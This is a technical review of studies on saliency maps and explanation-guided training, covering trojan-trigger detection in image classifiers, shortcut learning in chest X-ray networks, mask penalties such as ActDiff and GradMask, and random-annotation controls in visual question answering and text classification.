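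Casper and colleagues were mainly interested in tools that don't need images containing the trigger. Feature synthesis searches for a picture that pushes the network towards a chosen answer. If the search for "bullfrog" produces something like a yellow face, a person may guess the trigger. The researchers tested nine such tools on 12 triggers, which included patches, objects that occur naturally in photographs, such as forks, and styles applied to the whole image. A thousand people saw the synthesised pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best tools, people did well above chance but chose correctly less than half the time on average, and no tool worked for the styles.

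The two halves of the study are hard to compare because nobody asked people to find triggers from saliency maps, and a correlation cannot be converted into a share of correct guesses. But the synthesis tools succeeded in a situation where saliency maps cannot help, because a map shows only what is in the image someone chose to inspect. One of the tools also found faults nobody had planted. For example, adding a cat to a picture of a photocopier can make a network classify the photocopier as a printer. Casper and colleagues caution that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so real faults may be harder to find than trojans.

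### Comparing maps with radiologists

For real diseases, experts can mark where the disease is, and their markings can stand in for a planted answer. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and a separate group of radiologists outline them again as a human benchmark. It compared the second group's outlines and the maps from seven saliency methods with the first outlines, using IoU and the hit rate, which is the share of images in which the map's highest point fell inside the outline.

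Grad-CAM was generally the best method. Averaged over the ten findings, its IoU was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. For lung lesions, the IoU was 76.2% lower. A coarse grid like Grad-CAM's would produce this pattern even if the network relied on exactly the right region. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

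Wrong diagnoses don't explain the gap, because the comparison used only images in which the network had detected the finding. The clearest case is support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The network detected them very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but its maps had an IoU of only 0.163 and a hit rate of 35.7%. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The network used the device, and the map failed to show it.
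- The network used something else that goes with having a device, and the map was faithful.
- The network used one part of the device, such as the end of a tube, and the map was faithful but covered too little of the outline. This could explain a low IoU, but not so many misses.

The comparison with radiologists measures plausibility, and all three explanations predict a low score. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the network or the saliency method is at fault. To find out, one could erase the device from the image and run the network again. If the network's output stayed high, that would mean it was using something else, while a large drop would suggest that the map was wrong.

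A good score would be just as ambiguous, since some methods highlight conspicuous areas whatever the network does.

### Real shortcuts that maps exposed

Despite the failures in these tests, saliency maps have led people to real faults, such as models' reliance on the agar under the sugar beet leaves and on the dark corners of the skin photographs. Adebayo and colleagues list several more examples, including a well-known demonstration in which LIME showed that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

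Some of the most serious examples come from chest X-rays. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* describes work by DeGrave and colleagues on COVID-19 detection networks that relied on the letters marking the left or right side of the body, other annotations and the image borders instead of signs of disease in the lungs. These shortcuts are visible, sit in one place and have no medical meaning, so a doctor who sees one highlighted knows at once that something may be wrong. Another network used scanner type to detect hip fractures. Scanner type may leave faint traces across the whole image, which a map of regions is poorly suited to showing.

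The most convincing cases have evidence besides the map, such as the sugar beet network's lower accuracy on edited backgrounds or the pneumonia network's poor results at new hospitals. In each case, the map can suggest a feature to test, and the edited images or new data show whether the model depends on it. If the map wrongly suggests a shortcut, people run one unnecessary experiment. A missed shortcut is more dangerous, because people have no reason to run the experiment when the map looks right.

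### Recent practice in medicine

Some medical researchers still treat a sensible-looking saliency map as confirmation that a model relies on the right features. *A spatial correlation-guided deep fusion framework for multimodal lung cancer classification* (2026) shows Grad-CAM maps for 15 test cases and concludes that the model's 98% accuracy comes from medically relevant features rather than shortcuts. *PulmoX-Net* (2026) reports a more careful check, in which clinicians reviewed 100 maps of correctly classified chest X-rays. They rated the maps' plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average and saw attention to artefacts in 9% of them. If the lung cancer model had the same 9% rate, 15 randomly chosen maps would show no attention to artefacts about 24% of the time. Neither check would catch a shortcut that Grad-CAM does not display.

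*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) tested whether saliency maps help doctors make their own diagnoses. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about 25% less time. Some of the gain may have come from having already seen the images. The maps may also have helped simply by showing where the model suspected a tumour. Following the maps in this way is useful if the model is usually right, but it is a different skill from noticing when the model is wrong. Students in Bhusal and colleagues' study trusted the less accurate networks more, which suggests that the two can conflict.

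## Do models with better-placed saliency maps generalise better?

Viviano and colleagues found that training with annotation masks improved both saliency maps and generalisation (accuracy on data from a different source) on simple images they had generated, but on chest X-rays one often improved without the other. They had expected the two to improve together because they assumed that models that generalise well have maps on the features an expert would use. On this assumption, if a model fails at a new hospital because it relies on the wrong part of an X-ray, training that moves its saliency maps to the right part should also make it more accurate there.

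### The training methods

The researchers compared ordinary training with five methods that use a mask of the relevant region. Two of them, the loss of Ross and colleagues and GradMask, penalise gradients outside the mask. The other three use a masked copy of each image, which keeps the pixels inside the mask and shuffles those outside it:

- Masked training uses only the masked copies during training and full images during testing.
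- ActDiff (short for activation difference), which Viviano and colleagues introduced, uses both versions and penalises differences in the network's response to them.
- Adversarial invariance adds a second network that tries to tell, from the classifier's internal responses, which version the classifier received. The classifier learns to make the two indistinguishable.

For one image x, the ActDiff loss is

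cross-entropy + λ · ‖o(x_masked) − o(x)‖₂

where o(x) is the list of numbers that a layer near the output computes for x. Suppose this list is (4, 3) for the full image and (4, 0) for the masked copy. The distance between them is 3, and the second number must depend on something outside the mask, because only those pixels differ. The loss contains no saliency map, so nothing directly rewards the network for having a plausible one.

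All the classifiers were ResNet-18s, a standard 18-layer network, and the researchers trained each final version from ten random seeds. They computed maps with input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. For a mask of n pixels, they selected the n highest-scoring pixels in each map and measured their IoU with the mask. Because the two regions are the same size, an IoU of 0.40 means that about 57% of the selected pixels lie inside the mask.

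### What an AUC below 0.5 means

The experiments measured generalisation by AUC, the share of pairs of one positive and one negative image in which the model scores the positive image higher, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a model with an AUC well below that ranks most pairs the wrong way round, which it can't do without some information about the images. In these experiments, that information is a shortcut that predicted the right label in training but predicts the wrong one in testing.

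Suppose 90% of the sick patients in the training data come from hospital A and 90% of the healthy ones from hospital B, and the test data have the reverse proportions. A model that uses only the hospital to make predictions gives every image from A the same high score and every image from B the same low score. In training, it correctly ranks 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the pairs of one sick and one healthy patient and ties on 18%. Ties count half, so its AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. In the test, it ranks only 1% of pairs correctly and ties on 18%, so its AUC is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10.

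A rise from 0.20 to 0.50 is therefore a large change in behaviour, but it doesn't mean that the model can recognise the disease. The model may have stopped using the shortcut without learning anything else, or it may use both the shortcut and some real evidence, and their effects cancel out.

### Crosses, hearts and lungs

The first task was to tell images with one cross from images with two. Each training image also contained a small box, in the bottom left corner if there was one cross and in the bottom right if there were two. In the validation and test images, the corners were swapped. The ordinary network relied on the box and had an AUC of 0. Networks trained with ActDiff, adversarial invariance or masked training all learned to count crosses. Training with GradMask or the loss of Ross and colleagues was unstable and never reached the best accuracy, but it stopped the network from relying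 on the box. Across all the runs, IoU and AUC were positively correlated.

Masked training was an exception. The network generalised well even though its saliency maps highlighted the box. Shuffling had destroyed the box in every training image, so the network had never seen one.

The second task was to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two collections, PadChest and NIH. In the training data, 90% of patients with enlarged hearts came from PadChest, while in the validation and test data 90% came from NIH. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image, because the two collections differed at the edges and earlier work had found that networks used the patient's shoulder. The table's last column gives results for data in which the hospital did not predict the disease.

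| Method | AUC, shortcut reversed | IoU, input gradient | IoU, integrated gradients | IoU, occlusion | AUC, no shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Adversarial invariance | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
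| Ross and colleagues' loss | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.93 |

ActDiff and GradMask had much better maps than ordinary training and slightly higher AUCs, as the hypothesis predicts. But masked training had the highest AUC, even though its maps were no better overall than ordinary training's and highlighted the shoulders even more. The differences in AUC are also small compared with the variation between seeds. The standard error is about 0.02 for ActDiff's gain of 0.03, and about 0.03 for masked training's gain of 0.07.

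The third task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, front to back or back to front. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases were X-rayed in one direction, and in testing 90% were X-rayed in the other. The masks were boxes that radiologists drew around the signs of pneumonia.

| Method | AUC, shortcut reversed | IoU, input gradient | IoU, integrated gradients | IoU, occlusion | AUC, no shortcut |
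| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Masked training | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial invariance | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Ross and colleagues' loss | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.75 |

ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while its maps got worse by all three methods. (One passage in the paper describes a slight rise in ActDiff's IoU, but the table shows a fall.) GradMask had the best input-gradient maps, with about 29% of highlighted pixels inside the boxes compared with 18% for ordinary training, but its AUC was no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues count this as a failure to generalise, but it is still a large improvement on 0.20, so GradMask's better maps coincided with less harm from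 the shortcut.

The methods that use masked copies can substantially lower performance when there is no shortcut to remove. ActDiff's AUC for enlarged hearts was 0.63, compared with 0.93 for ordinary training, and masked training did no better than guessing on pneumonia. The two gradient penalties barely lowered performance.

### How much the penalties contributed

Viviano and colleagues first searched for each penalty weight between 0.0001 and 10. They suspected that even the lowest value was too strong for ActDiff when there was no shortcut, so they searched again with weights down to 10⁻¹⁶. For enlarged hearts without a shortcut, the second search gave a weight of 10⁻¹⁶, which effectively turns the penalty off, and the AUC returned to 0.93.

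For pneumonia with the shortcut, the wider search chose a weight of about 10⁻¹², and the AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than the original 0.68. Viviano and colleagues suggest that ActDiff is a powerful penalty on this dataset because the masks are small. But at a weight that small, the distance between the network's two responses would have to be in the hundreds of billions to matter as much as the prediction error. Training in smaller steps is a more likely cause of much of the improvement, because the learning rate was about 0.01 for ordinary training and 0.000017 for this version of ActDiff.

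The choice of validation data also mattered. When the validation images had the same shortcut as the training images, ActDiff's AUC on the test images was only 0.33, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training. For this test, the researchers kept ActDiff's original learning rate but set the penalty weight to 1 instead of 1.6. ActDiff's success on pneumonia therefore seems to have depended on the researchers using validation images with the shortcut reversed to decide which stage of training to keep.

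The poor results for the loss of Ross and colleagues are also open to doubt, because the penalty was probably too weak to have much effect. On both X-ray tasks with a shortcut, the search chose a weight of 0.0001, the lowest value available. The right weight depends on the data, but Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000. Raising the weight to 1 in the test with unreversed validation images did not help, with AUCs of 0.59 for hearts and 0.36 for pneumonia, compared with 0.64 and 0.37 for ordinary training.

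These problems make it hard to say which method works best. They matter less when testing whether good saliency maps correlate with good generalisation, because that only requires networks that differ in both, whatever caused the differences.

### Why the link might be weak

One possible explanation is that the shortcut is also inside the mask, or has no particular location. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the root cause of poor generalisation may not always be in a region that one can outline. The direction of the X-rays changes how the lungs look, as well as the shoulders and torso, so a network might recognise the view from the pixels inside a pneumonia box. Moving the saliency map into the box would not prevent this. GradMask's results on pneumonia, with better maps but an AUC near 0.5, are consistent with this explanation.

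Masked training can produce the opposite mismatch, where a model generalises well but its saliency maps are poor. Viviano and colleagues propose that a convolutional network can learn a filter from the features inside the mask and then respond to similar features outside it. For example, a filter that detects the corners of a cross may also respond to the corners of a box. This need not harm the predictions, because ResNet-18 averages its filter responses over the whole image before it classifies, so a box would add roughly the same amount to the score whichever corner of the image it was in. A map of contributions could then highlight the box correctly, even though the box's position has no effect on the answer.

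The masks may also be poor descriptions of the relevant evidence. A circle around the middle of a chest X-ray includes much besides the heart, and a box around a patch of pneumonia includes healthy tissue. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) investigated where the useful information lies without relying on saliency maps, by removing parts of chest X-rays from PadChest and measuring how well networks could still detect five conditions. For all five, networks trained on full images did better on images without the lungs than on images with only the lungs. A network trained and tested on images with a whole box around the lungs removed still had an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view.

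Some of the information outside the lungs is legitimate evidence rather than a shortcut. The heart lies outside the lung masks, and fluid around the lungs can be visible outside them too, so a penalty on everything outside the mask would discourage models from using this evidence. The pattern was different for photographs of the retina, which doctors use to diagnose glaucoma by examining the optic disc. Networks that saw only the disc had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for full images and 0.58 for images without the disc. A mask of the disc seems to capture most of the evidence for glaucoma, so better maps might be more useful there.

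Faulty maps are harder to rule out. ActDiff's IoU rose under all three saliency methods on the heart task and fell under all three on pneumonia, so a fault in one method is unlikely to explain the mismatch. But all three could highlight regions that a network does not need, as input gradients did in Shah and colleagues' experiment with digits and patterns. Testing Viviano and colleagues' networks on images with the outside region removed would help show whether the networks depend on that region or the maps are wrong.

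Viviano and colleagues warn against concluding that IoU and generalisation are unrelated. They used small medical datasets and very large shifts between training and test data, and the results of some methods varied a lot between seeds. Their experiments do show that a model's IoU is not enough to tell whether it generalises well.

### A similar result for text

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, studied the same question with a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They trained it on short extracts with marked words and tested it on longer reviews from other sources. One version penalised differences between the marked words and the attention weights in the model's last layer. Another used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights from every layer, and required the resulting map to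 match the marked words almost as closely as possible.

They then computed maps with DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the network and was not used in training. The plausibility scores in the table are AUCs, in percent, that measure how well a map ranks the marked words above the others. The F1 scores are averages over 15 seeds.

| Training | Plausibility of the trained map | Plausibility of the DecompX map | F1, same source | F1, long film reviews | F1, Amazon reviews |
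| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | – | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 83.9 |
| Penalty on last-layer attention | 78.6 (was 35.6) | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 84.1 |
| Strict match for attention rollout | 89.1 (was 27.9) | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 81.4 |

The first penalty improved the trained map and slightly improved accuracy on the new sources, but the DecompX map hardly changed. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model satisfied the penalty in its last layer and kept using other words in earlier layers. Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer seeds with very poor results.

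The strict version made both maps much more plausible, which is better evidence that the model relied on the marked words, but its accuracy fell by 1.5 to 2.5 points on every new source. Accuracy fell more on the original source, by 3.3 points, so the problem may not be specific to generalisation. The new reviews also had no known shortcut that reversed, so the test is weaker evidence about cases like the grey squares, where the model has a definite shortcut to unlearn.

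### Chest X-rays in 2026

Recent work on chest X-rays confirms that training can move saliency maps a long way without much change in accuracy. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained four networks to detect 14 abnormalities in VinDr-CXR, a collection of X-rays from Vietnam with boxes drawn by radiologists. They penalised Grad-CAM scores outside the boxes for each abnormality.

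| Network | Share of map inside boxes, ordinary | Share inside boxes, with penalty | F1, ordinary | F1, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 14.0% | 62.5% | 0.690 | 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.2% | 55.1% | 0.617 | 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 6.0% | 40.3% | 0.632 | 0.618 |
| Swin-B | 9.5% | 57.0% | 0.683 | 0.699 |

The network whose F1 improved most also had the most improved maps, but EfficientNet-B1's maps improved almost as much with no real gain in F1. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

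An earlier study by the same researchers, Faruqui and Dubey's *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026), used many more models. They trained 224 networks on seven conditions from the same collection, varying the form and strength of the penalty. As the penalty grew, median accuracy stayed about the same, but mean accuracy fell slightly because some networks did worse. Both studies tested the networks on images from the same collection used for training, where any shortcut would still work, so these results don't rule out a benefit at another hospital.

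Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, did test networks at other hospitals, although they did not train the maps. They trained two networks on the NIH collection and tested them there, at Stanford, and on X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi. For each prediction, they measured how strongly the map was concentrated on the chest:

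(share of the map inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

For the convolutional network, this score was almost the same on average at all three sites. But on the findings each site shared with NIH, the network's AUC for detecting disease fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. Cleaner labels may explain the rise. The maps did shift for individual findings. They were less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford, but also for four of ten in Hanoi, where the average AUC was higher.

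The researchers also checked whether individual positive predictions were more likely to be correct when their maps were well placed. An AUC of 0.5 means the score separates correct predictions from false alarms no better than chance.

| Site | Map's concentration on the chest | Network's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

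The maps helped detect errors only in Hanoi, and less than the network's own confidence did. At NIH, among predictions with similar confidence, those with maps more concentrated on the chest were slightly more likely to be false alarms. As a result, adding the map score to an error detector that Chapagai and colleagues had calibrated at NIH made it worse in Hanoi. They point out that a confident false alarm, like a correct prediction, rests on strong evidence that is usually in the chest. Being inside the chest is a weak requirement, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more precise measure of map quality would do better.

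### Results in favour of guiding the map

Other studies report that training with better maps does improve generalisation. *Divisive Decisions* (2025), which uses human markings of the important regions, finds this for detecting computer-generated faces and fake irises presented to eye scanners. It also includes chest X-rays, but only with test images from the same source as the training images. The pneumonia results may differ because people can mark where a generated face is flawed, whereas the view of an X-ray affects the whole image.

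*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) combines map guidance with adversarial training and reports strong accuracy on most pairs of training and test sources. Using both makes it harder to tell how much the map guidance contributed. The paper also warns that enforcing a stable map can hurt when the features that determine the label differ between sources.

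Hong and colleagues offer a theoretical argument as well as experiments. They divide an image into the object and its background, and show that if only the background changes between two sources, a model that ignores the background will change its predictions less. The argument assumes that the model really ignores the background, but a penalty on the saliency map may not ensure this, as the patch with a zero gradient showed.

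In their experiments, a second network learned the masks, so the results don't directly test human annotations. They trained on one of four photograph collections and tested on another, covering all 12 combinations. In eight combinations, their method was the most accurate of the five they compared, but in the other four it did worse than ordinary training. On average it beat ordinary training by 1.3 percentage points, but the difference ranged from 6.6 points better to 7.6 points worse.

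## How much does the content of the annotation matter?

A model trained with annotation masks may improve because of what people marked or only because of the extra penalty. Training it again with uninformative masks can show which. In visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image, random masks worked as well as human ones. In some later experiments with more accurate masks, the content of the masks did help.

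### Ranking image regions as people do

Visual question answering models often guess from the question alone. A model asked "What colour are the bananas?" may answer "yellow" even if the bananas in the picture are green. The VQA-CP dataset tests for this by changing how common each answer is between the training and test data. For example, the most common answer to "What sport...?" might be tennis in the training data and volleyball in the test data.

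In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried to make a model rely more on the picture by using 40,554 human attention maps, which covered about 6% of the data. Another group had collected these maps by giving people a question and a blurred picture, and letting them sharpen parts of the picture until they could answer.

The model divides each picture into regions, and HINT scores every region twice. The human score compares the average attention inside the region with the average outside it:

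inside / (inside + outside)

For example, averages of 0.6 and 0.2 give a score of 0.75. The model's score for a region is the sum of the derivatives of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features. For each pair of regions that the model and people rank in opposite orders, the loss adds the difference between the model's two scores. Suppose people rank three regions A, B and C, from most to least important, and the model's scores for them are 1, 3 and 2. The model ranks A below both B and C, so the loss is 2 + 1 = 3. The total loss also includes the usual prediction error.

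HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%, and on the ordinary version of the dataset from 62.9% to 63.4%. Applying the same ranking loss to the model's attention weights did not help on VQA-CP (39.4%). Selvaraju and colleagues argue that a model can attend to the right region without using it in later layers, whereas a gradient depends on the whole network. In their tests, the gradient scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with occlusion, compared with 0.10 for attention.

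The gain varied widely by type of question, however. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.3% on yes/no questions but only from 43.0% to 45.9% on the "other" questions, and it fell from 12.0% to 10.6% on questions about numbers. Counting objects requires looking at the picture, so one would expect better use of the picture to improve accuracy on those questions.

### Random regions worked as well

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with different region scores. They tested HINT and a related method, SCR (self-critical reasoning), which penalises the model when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one. The human scores came from attention maps for HINT and from people's written explanations for SCR. They created reversed scores by subtracting each human score from 1. The table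 gives average accuracy on the VQA-CP test data over five runs.

| Region scores | HINT | SCR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Human, reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between human and uninformative scores were not statistically significant. More importantly, they were at most 0.2 points, while the total gain was at least 7.9 points.

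Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the penalty acts as general regularisation, which weakens the model's bias toward answers that are common in training. In VQA-CP, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training data and less common in the test data. If "no" is right for 70% of the yes/no questions in training and 30% in testing, a model that always answers "no" scores 30% on the test questions, while one that guesses at random scores 50%. Switching from "no" to random guessing would therefore raise the score by 20 points, even if the model made no use of the image.

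To test this explanation, they replaced the region scores with a penalty that pushes the model's scores for all answers, including the correct one, towards zero. With this penalty, which needs no annotations, the model reached 48.9% when they applied it to a fixed 1% of the training examples and 48.2% when they applied it to all of them. Selvaraju and colleagues had found that human maps for 1.5% of the data gave a gain of about 5 points. As in the toy colour task, a few annotations seemed to help a lot, but the 1% result shows that a small set of examples can produce such a gain without annotations.

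The form of HINT's loss suggests how a random ranking could have a general effect. Halving all the model's region scores leaves their order unchanged but halves the loss, so any ranking that the model doesn't already match creates some pressure towards smaller gradients. The model can't learn a ranking that changes on every pass, so shrinking its gradients is one of the few ways it can reduce the loss.

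Shrestha and colleagues also point to a fall in training accuracy, which is much weaker evidence than the random scores. HINT lowered accuracy on the training data from 84.0% to 73.9%, and they say that a model that truly used the picture would improve on both training and test data. But a model can lose training accuracy by giving up a shortcut, as Schramowski and colleagues' clothing classifier did while improving greatly on the test data.

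SCR's results also differ in a way that the totals don't show. On the "other" questions, accuracy was 48.0% with human scores, 46.4% with reversed scores and 45.1% with random ones, compared with 47.2% for ordinary training. Random scores offset this with higher accuracy on yes/no questions, 74.7% compared with 70.3% for human scores. The human scores may have contained some useful information, or the random ones may just have disrupted the model more. For HINT, the gap on "other" questions was at most 0.6 points.

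With HINT, training on human scores moved the model's saliency maps slightly towards the human maps, with no clear improvement in overall accuracy. The rank correlation between the model's region scores and human attention was 0.10 after training on human scores, about 0.05 after training on random scores, and close to 0 after training on reversed scores.

### Marks that match what the model receives

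The result does not hold for every method. On computer-generated scenes where the distribution of answers changed between training and testing, *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) reached 43.8% accuracy with correct annotations and 33.3% with random ones, compared with 36.8% for ordinary training.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that the content of the annotations had little chance to help in many earlier experiments. Visual question answering models usually receive a list of features from an object detector instead of the picture. If the detector mistakes a cow for a horse, marking that region as relevant to "What animal is in the picture?" teaches the model to rely on wrong information. In their experiments with GQA, a large set of questions about photographs, the model's input included all the relevant information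 for only 30% of the training questions.

The researchers corrected this by adding missing objects to the training inputs and fixing wrong names and attributes. They also compared two ways of choosing which objects to mark. The usual way marks any detected object that overlaps the right location. The stricter way also requires the object's name and attributes to be right, which reduced the marked objects from 5.4 to 2.6 per question.

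The table shows how much each method changed accuracy compared with training on the same inputs without that method. The test questions had a different distribution of answers from the training questions, and the detector supplied everything needed to answer them.

| Method | Original inputs, marked by location | Corrected inputs, marked by location | Corrected inputs, marked by location and content |
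| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VisFIS | +1.7 | +3.9 | +6.3 |
| Attention alignment | −0.7 | +1.5 | +3.6 |
| HINT | −1.1 | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| SCR | +0.2 | +1.4 | +1.8 |

The last two columns are good evidence that content matters, because the inputs and training methods are the same and only the marks differ. More accurate marks added 2.2 to 2.4 points for VisFIS and attention alignment, but less than 1 point for HINT and SCR. Correcting the inputs helped more than any of the marks, raising accuracy on these questions from 55.9% to 62.5% without guidance.

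A computer program wrote the GQA questions from lists of the objects in each picture, so the relevant objects are known exactly. When Reich and Schultz repeated the experiment with the human attention maps used for HINT, they found no consistent benefit. People made those maps by sharpening parts of a blurred picture, and they may have revealed places that don't matter, which would make their marks less precise. The questions in the repeated experiment were also harder to tie to particular objects, and the available object lists covered only 80 kinds of object, compared with 1,702 for GQA. The comparison therefore does not show that computed marks are better than human ones.

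### Masks from a segmentation program

Hand-drawn masks are expensive, so some researchers generate masks with a program such as SAM (the Segment Anything Model), which divides any picture into objects without using information about the classifier's task. Hong and colleagues argue that such masks can do harm. In one of their examples, the picture shows dogs but the mask mostly covers the surroundings.

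In their preliminary experiment, they tested already trained classifiers on images in which everything outside a mask was blurred. On the VOC2007 photographs, an ordinary classifier's accuracy was 85.4% with the original images, 80.0% with SAM's masks and 85.9% with masks from the network they had trained to produce them. On the LabelMe photographs, the figures were 80.8%, 75.1% and 81.1%, in the same order.

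This shows that SAM's masks sometimes removed evidence the classifier needed, but not what happens when a model trains on them. The comparison also favours the learned masks, because their network was trained to select regions that keep a classifier's confidence high.

A second experiment did use the masks for training. It also trained the classifier to match its saliency map to a deliberately crude target, the brightness of each pixel.

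| Target for the saliency map | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.6% | 80.3% | 99.95% | 81.8% |
| SAM's masks | 85.5% | 77.7% | 99.80% | 79.7% |
| Brightness | 86.9% | 78.8% | 99.86% | 80.1% |
| Learned masks | 86.9% | 80.2% | 99.98% | 82.5% |

Hong and colleagues write that SAM's masks and the brightness maps improved performance over no guidance, but accuracy fell in seven of the eight comparisons. These drops support their broader claim that poor masks can be worse than none. The benefit of good masks is less clear. The learned masks' largest gain over no guidance was 1.3 points, on VOC2007, where brightness did equally well. Brightness also beat SAM's masks on all four collections, so a mask that outlines objects is not necessarily a better target than one that doesn't.

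### Marked words and word lists

In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on short film reviews with marked words and tested it on reviews from other sources. They tried several saliency methods and several ways of measuring the distance between the saliency map and the marks. The table shows results for gradient times input, with the average absolute difference as the penalty. For the last row, they marked every word that appeared in a general dictionary of emotional language, without reading the reviews.

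| Source of the marks | Same source | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| People, for each review | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Word lists | 94.5% | 92.0% | 94.1% | 95.8% |

Accuracy barely changed on reviews from the same source but rose on reviews from all other sources. The word lists did about as well as the marks for individual reviews, which suggests that knowing which words usually express an opinion was enough. The lists can't capture how a word works in a particular sentence, and they were less useful on artificial sentences designed to test specific language skills.

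The effect depended heavily on how the researchers applied the penalty. When a separately trained network produced the saliency map and the penalty was cross-entropy, the same human marks lowered accuracy on long film reviews to 74.7%. Random variation was also large. Each result is an average over three runs, and the standard deviation for ordinary training on long film reviews was 6.8 points, more than the gain from human marks.

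Ferreira and colleagues give reason to suspect that some gains of this kind do not come from the marked words. When they applied an ordinary penalty to attention rollout, the map's plausibility score rose only from 27.9 to 28.7, where 50 is chance, but the average F1 on long film reviews rose from 91.0 to 92.7. The model had evidently not learned to match the marks, so the improvement is hard to attribute to them.

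Marks can also be correct but unhelpful. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* describes a classifier that must distinguish requests to set an alarm from requests to check one. A saliency method applied to a large language model may highlight "set" and "alarm" in a request to set one. Both words are relevant, but "check" is the word that separates the two kinds of request, since "alarm" appears in both and "set" may also appear in a request to check which alarms are set.

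The paper proposes to fix this by giving the large model the full list of possible labels before asking it to classify the text. The method then scores each word much as LIME does, and combines these scores with those from LIME itself and integrated gradients to make the training target. The paper reports better accuracy and robustness, which fits the idea that a useful mark has to distinguish between the labels.

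### Marking moments instead of features

Researchers have also used explanation penalties to teach an agent what people want. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and chooses the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the agent then learns to earn a high reward from it. In *Tell me why*, Karalus (2024) let the person also mark the moments in each clip that explained the choice. Karalus used SmoothGrad to score how much each moment mattered to the reward model, and penalised the model when these scores differed from the marks.

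Karalus tested this on three simulated robots with 700 comparisons and a simulated teacher. The teacher's marks came from applying integrated gradients to an agent that had already learned the task. When the teacher made no mistakes, average rewards during training were higher with the marks for all three robots, but the advantage was conclusive for only one. The agents eventually reached the same reward with or without the marks.

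The method also includes a second penalty that keeps most of the saliency scores small, whatever the teacher marks. Karalus compared the full method with training that used neither penalty, so the faster learning might come from the second one. A simulated teacher with random marks would help separate the effects of the two penalties.

### What a sound control needs

A random mask should match the human masks in size and shape, because scattered pixels and one solid region can affect training differently. Using the human mask from another image ensures this, but if most photographs have the object in the middle, that mask will often still cover the object. Researchers should therefore also move the mask to a random position.

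Deliberately wrong masks provide a stronger test, since a method that learns from the annotations' content should do worse with them than with random ones. But reversing a mask can also change the strength of the penalty. If the object fills 10% of the image, a penalty on everything outside it covers 90% of the pixels, while the reversed penalty covers only 10%.

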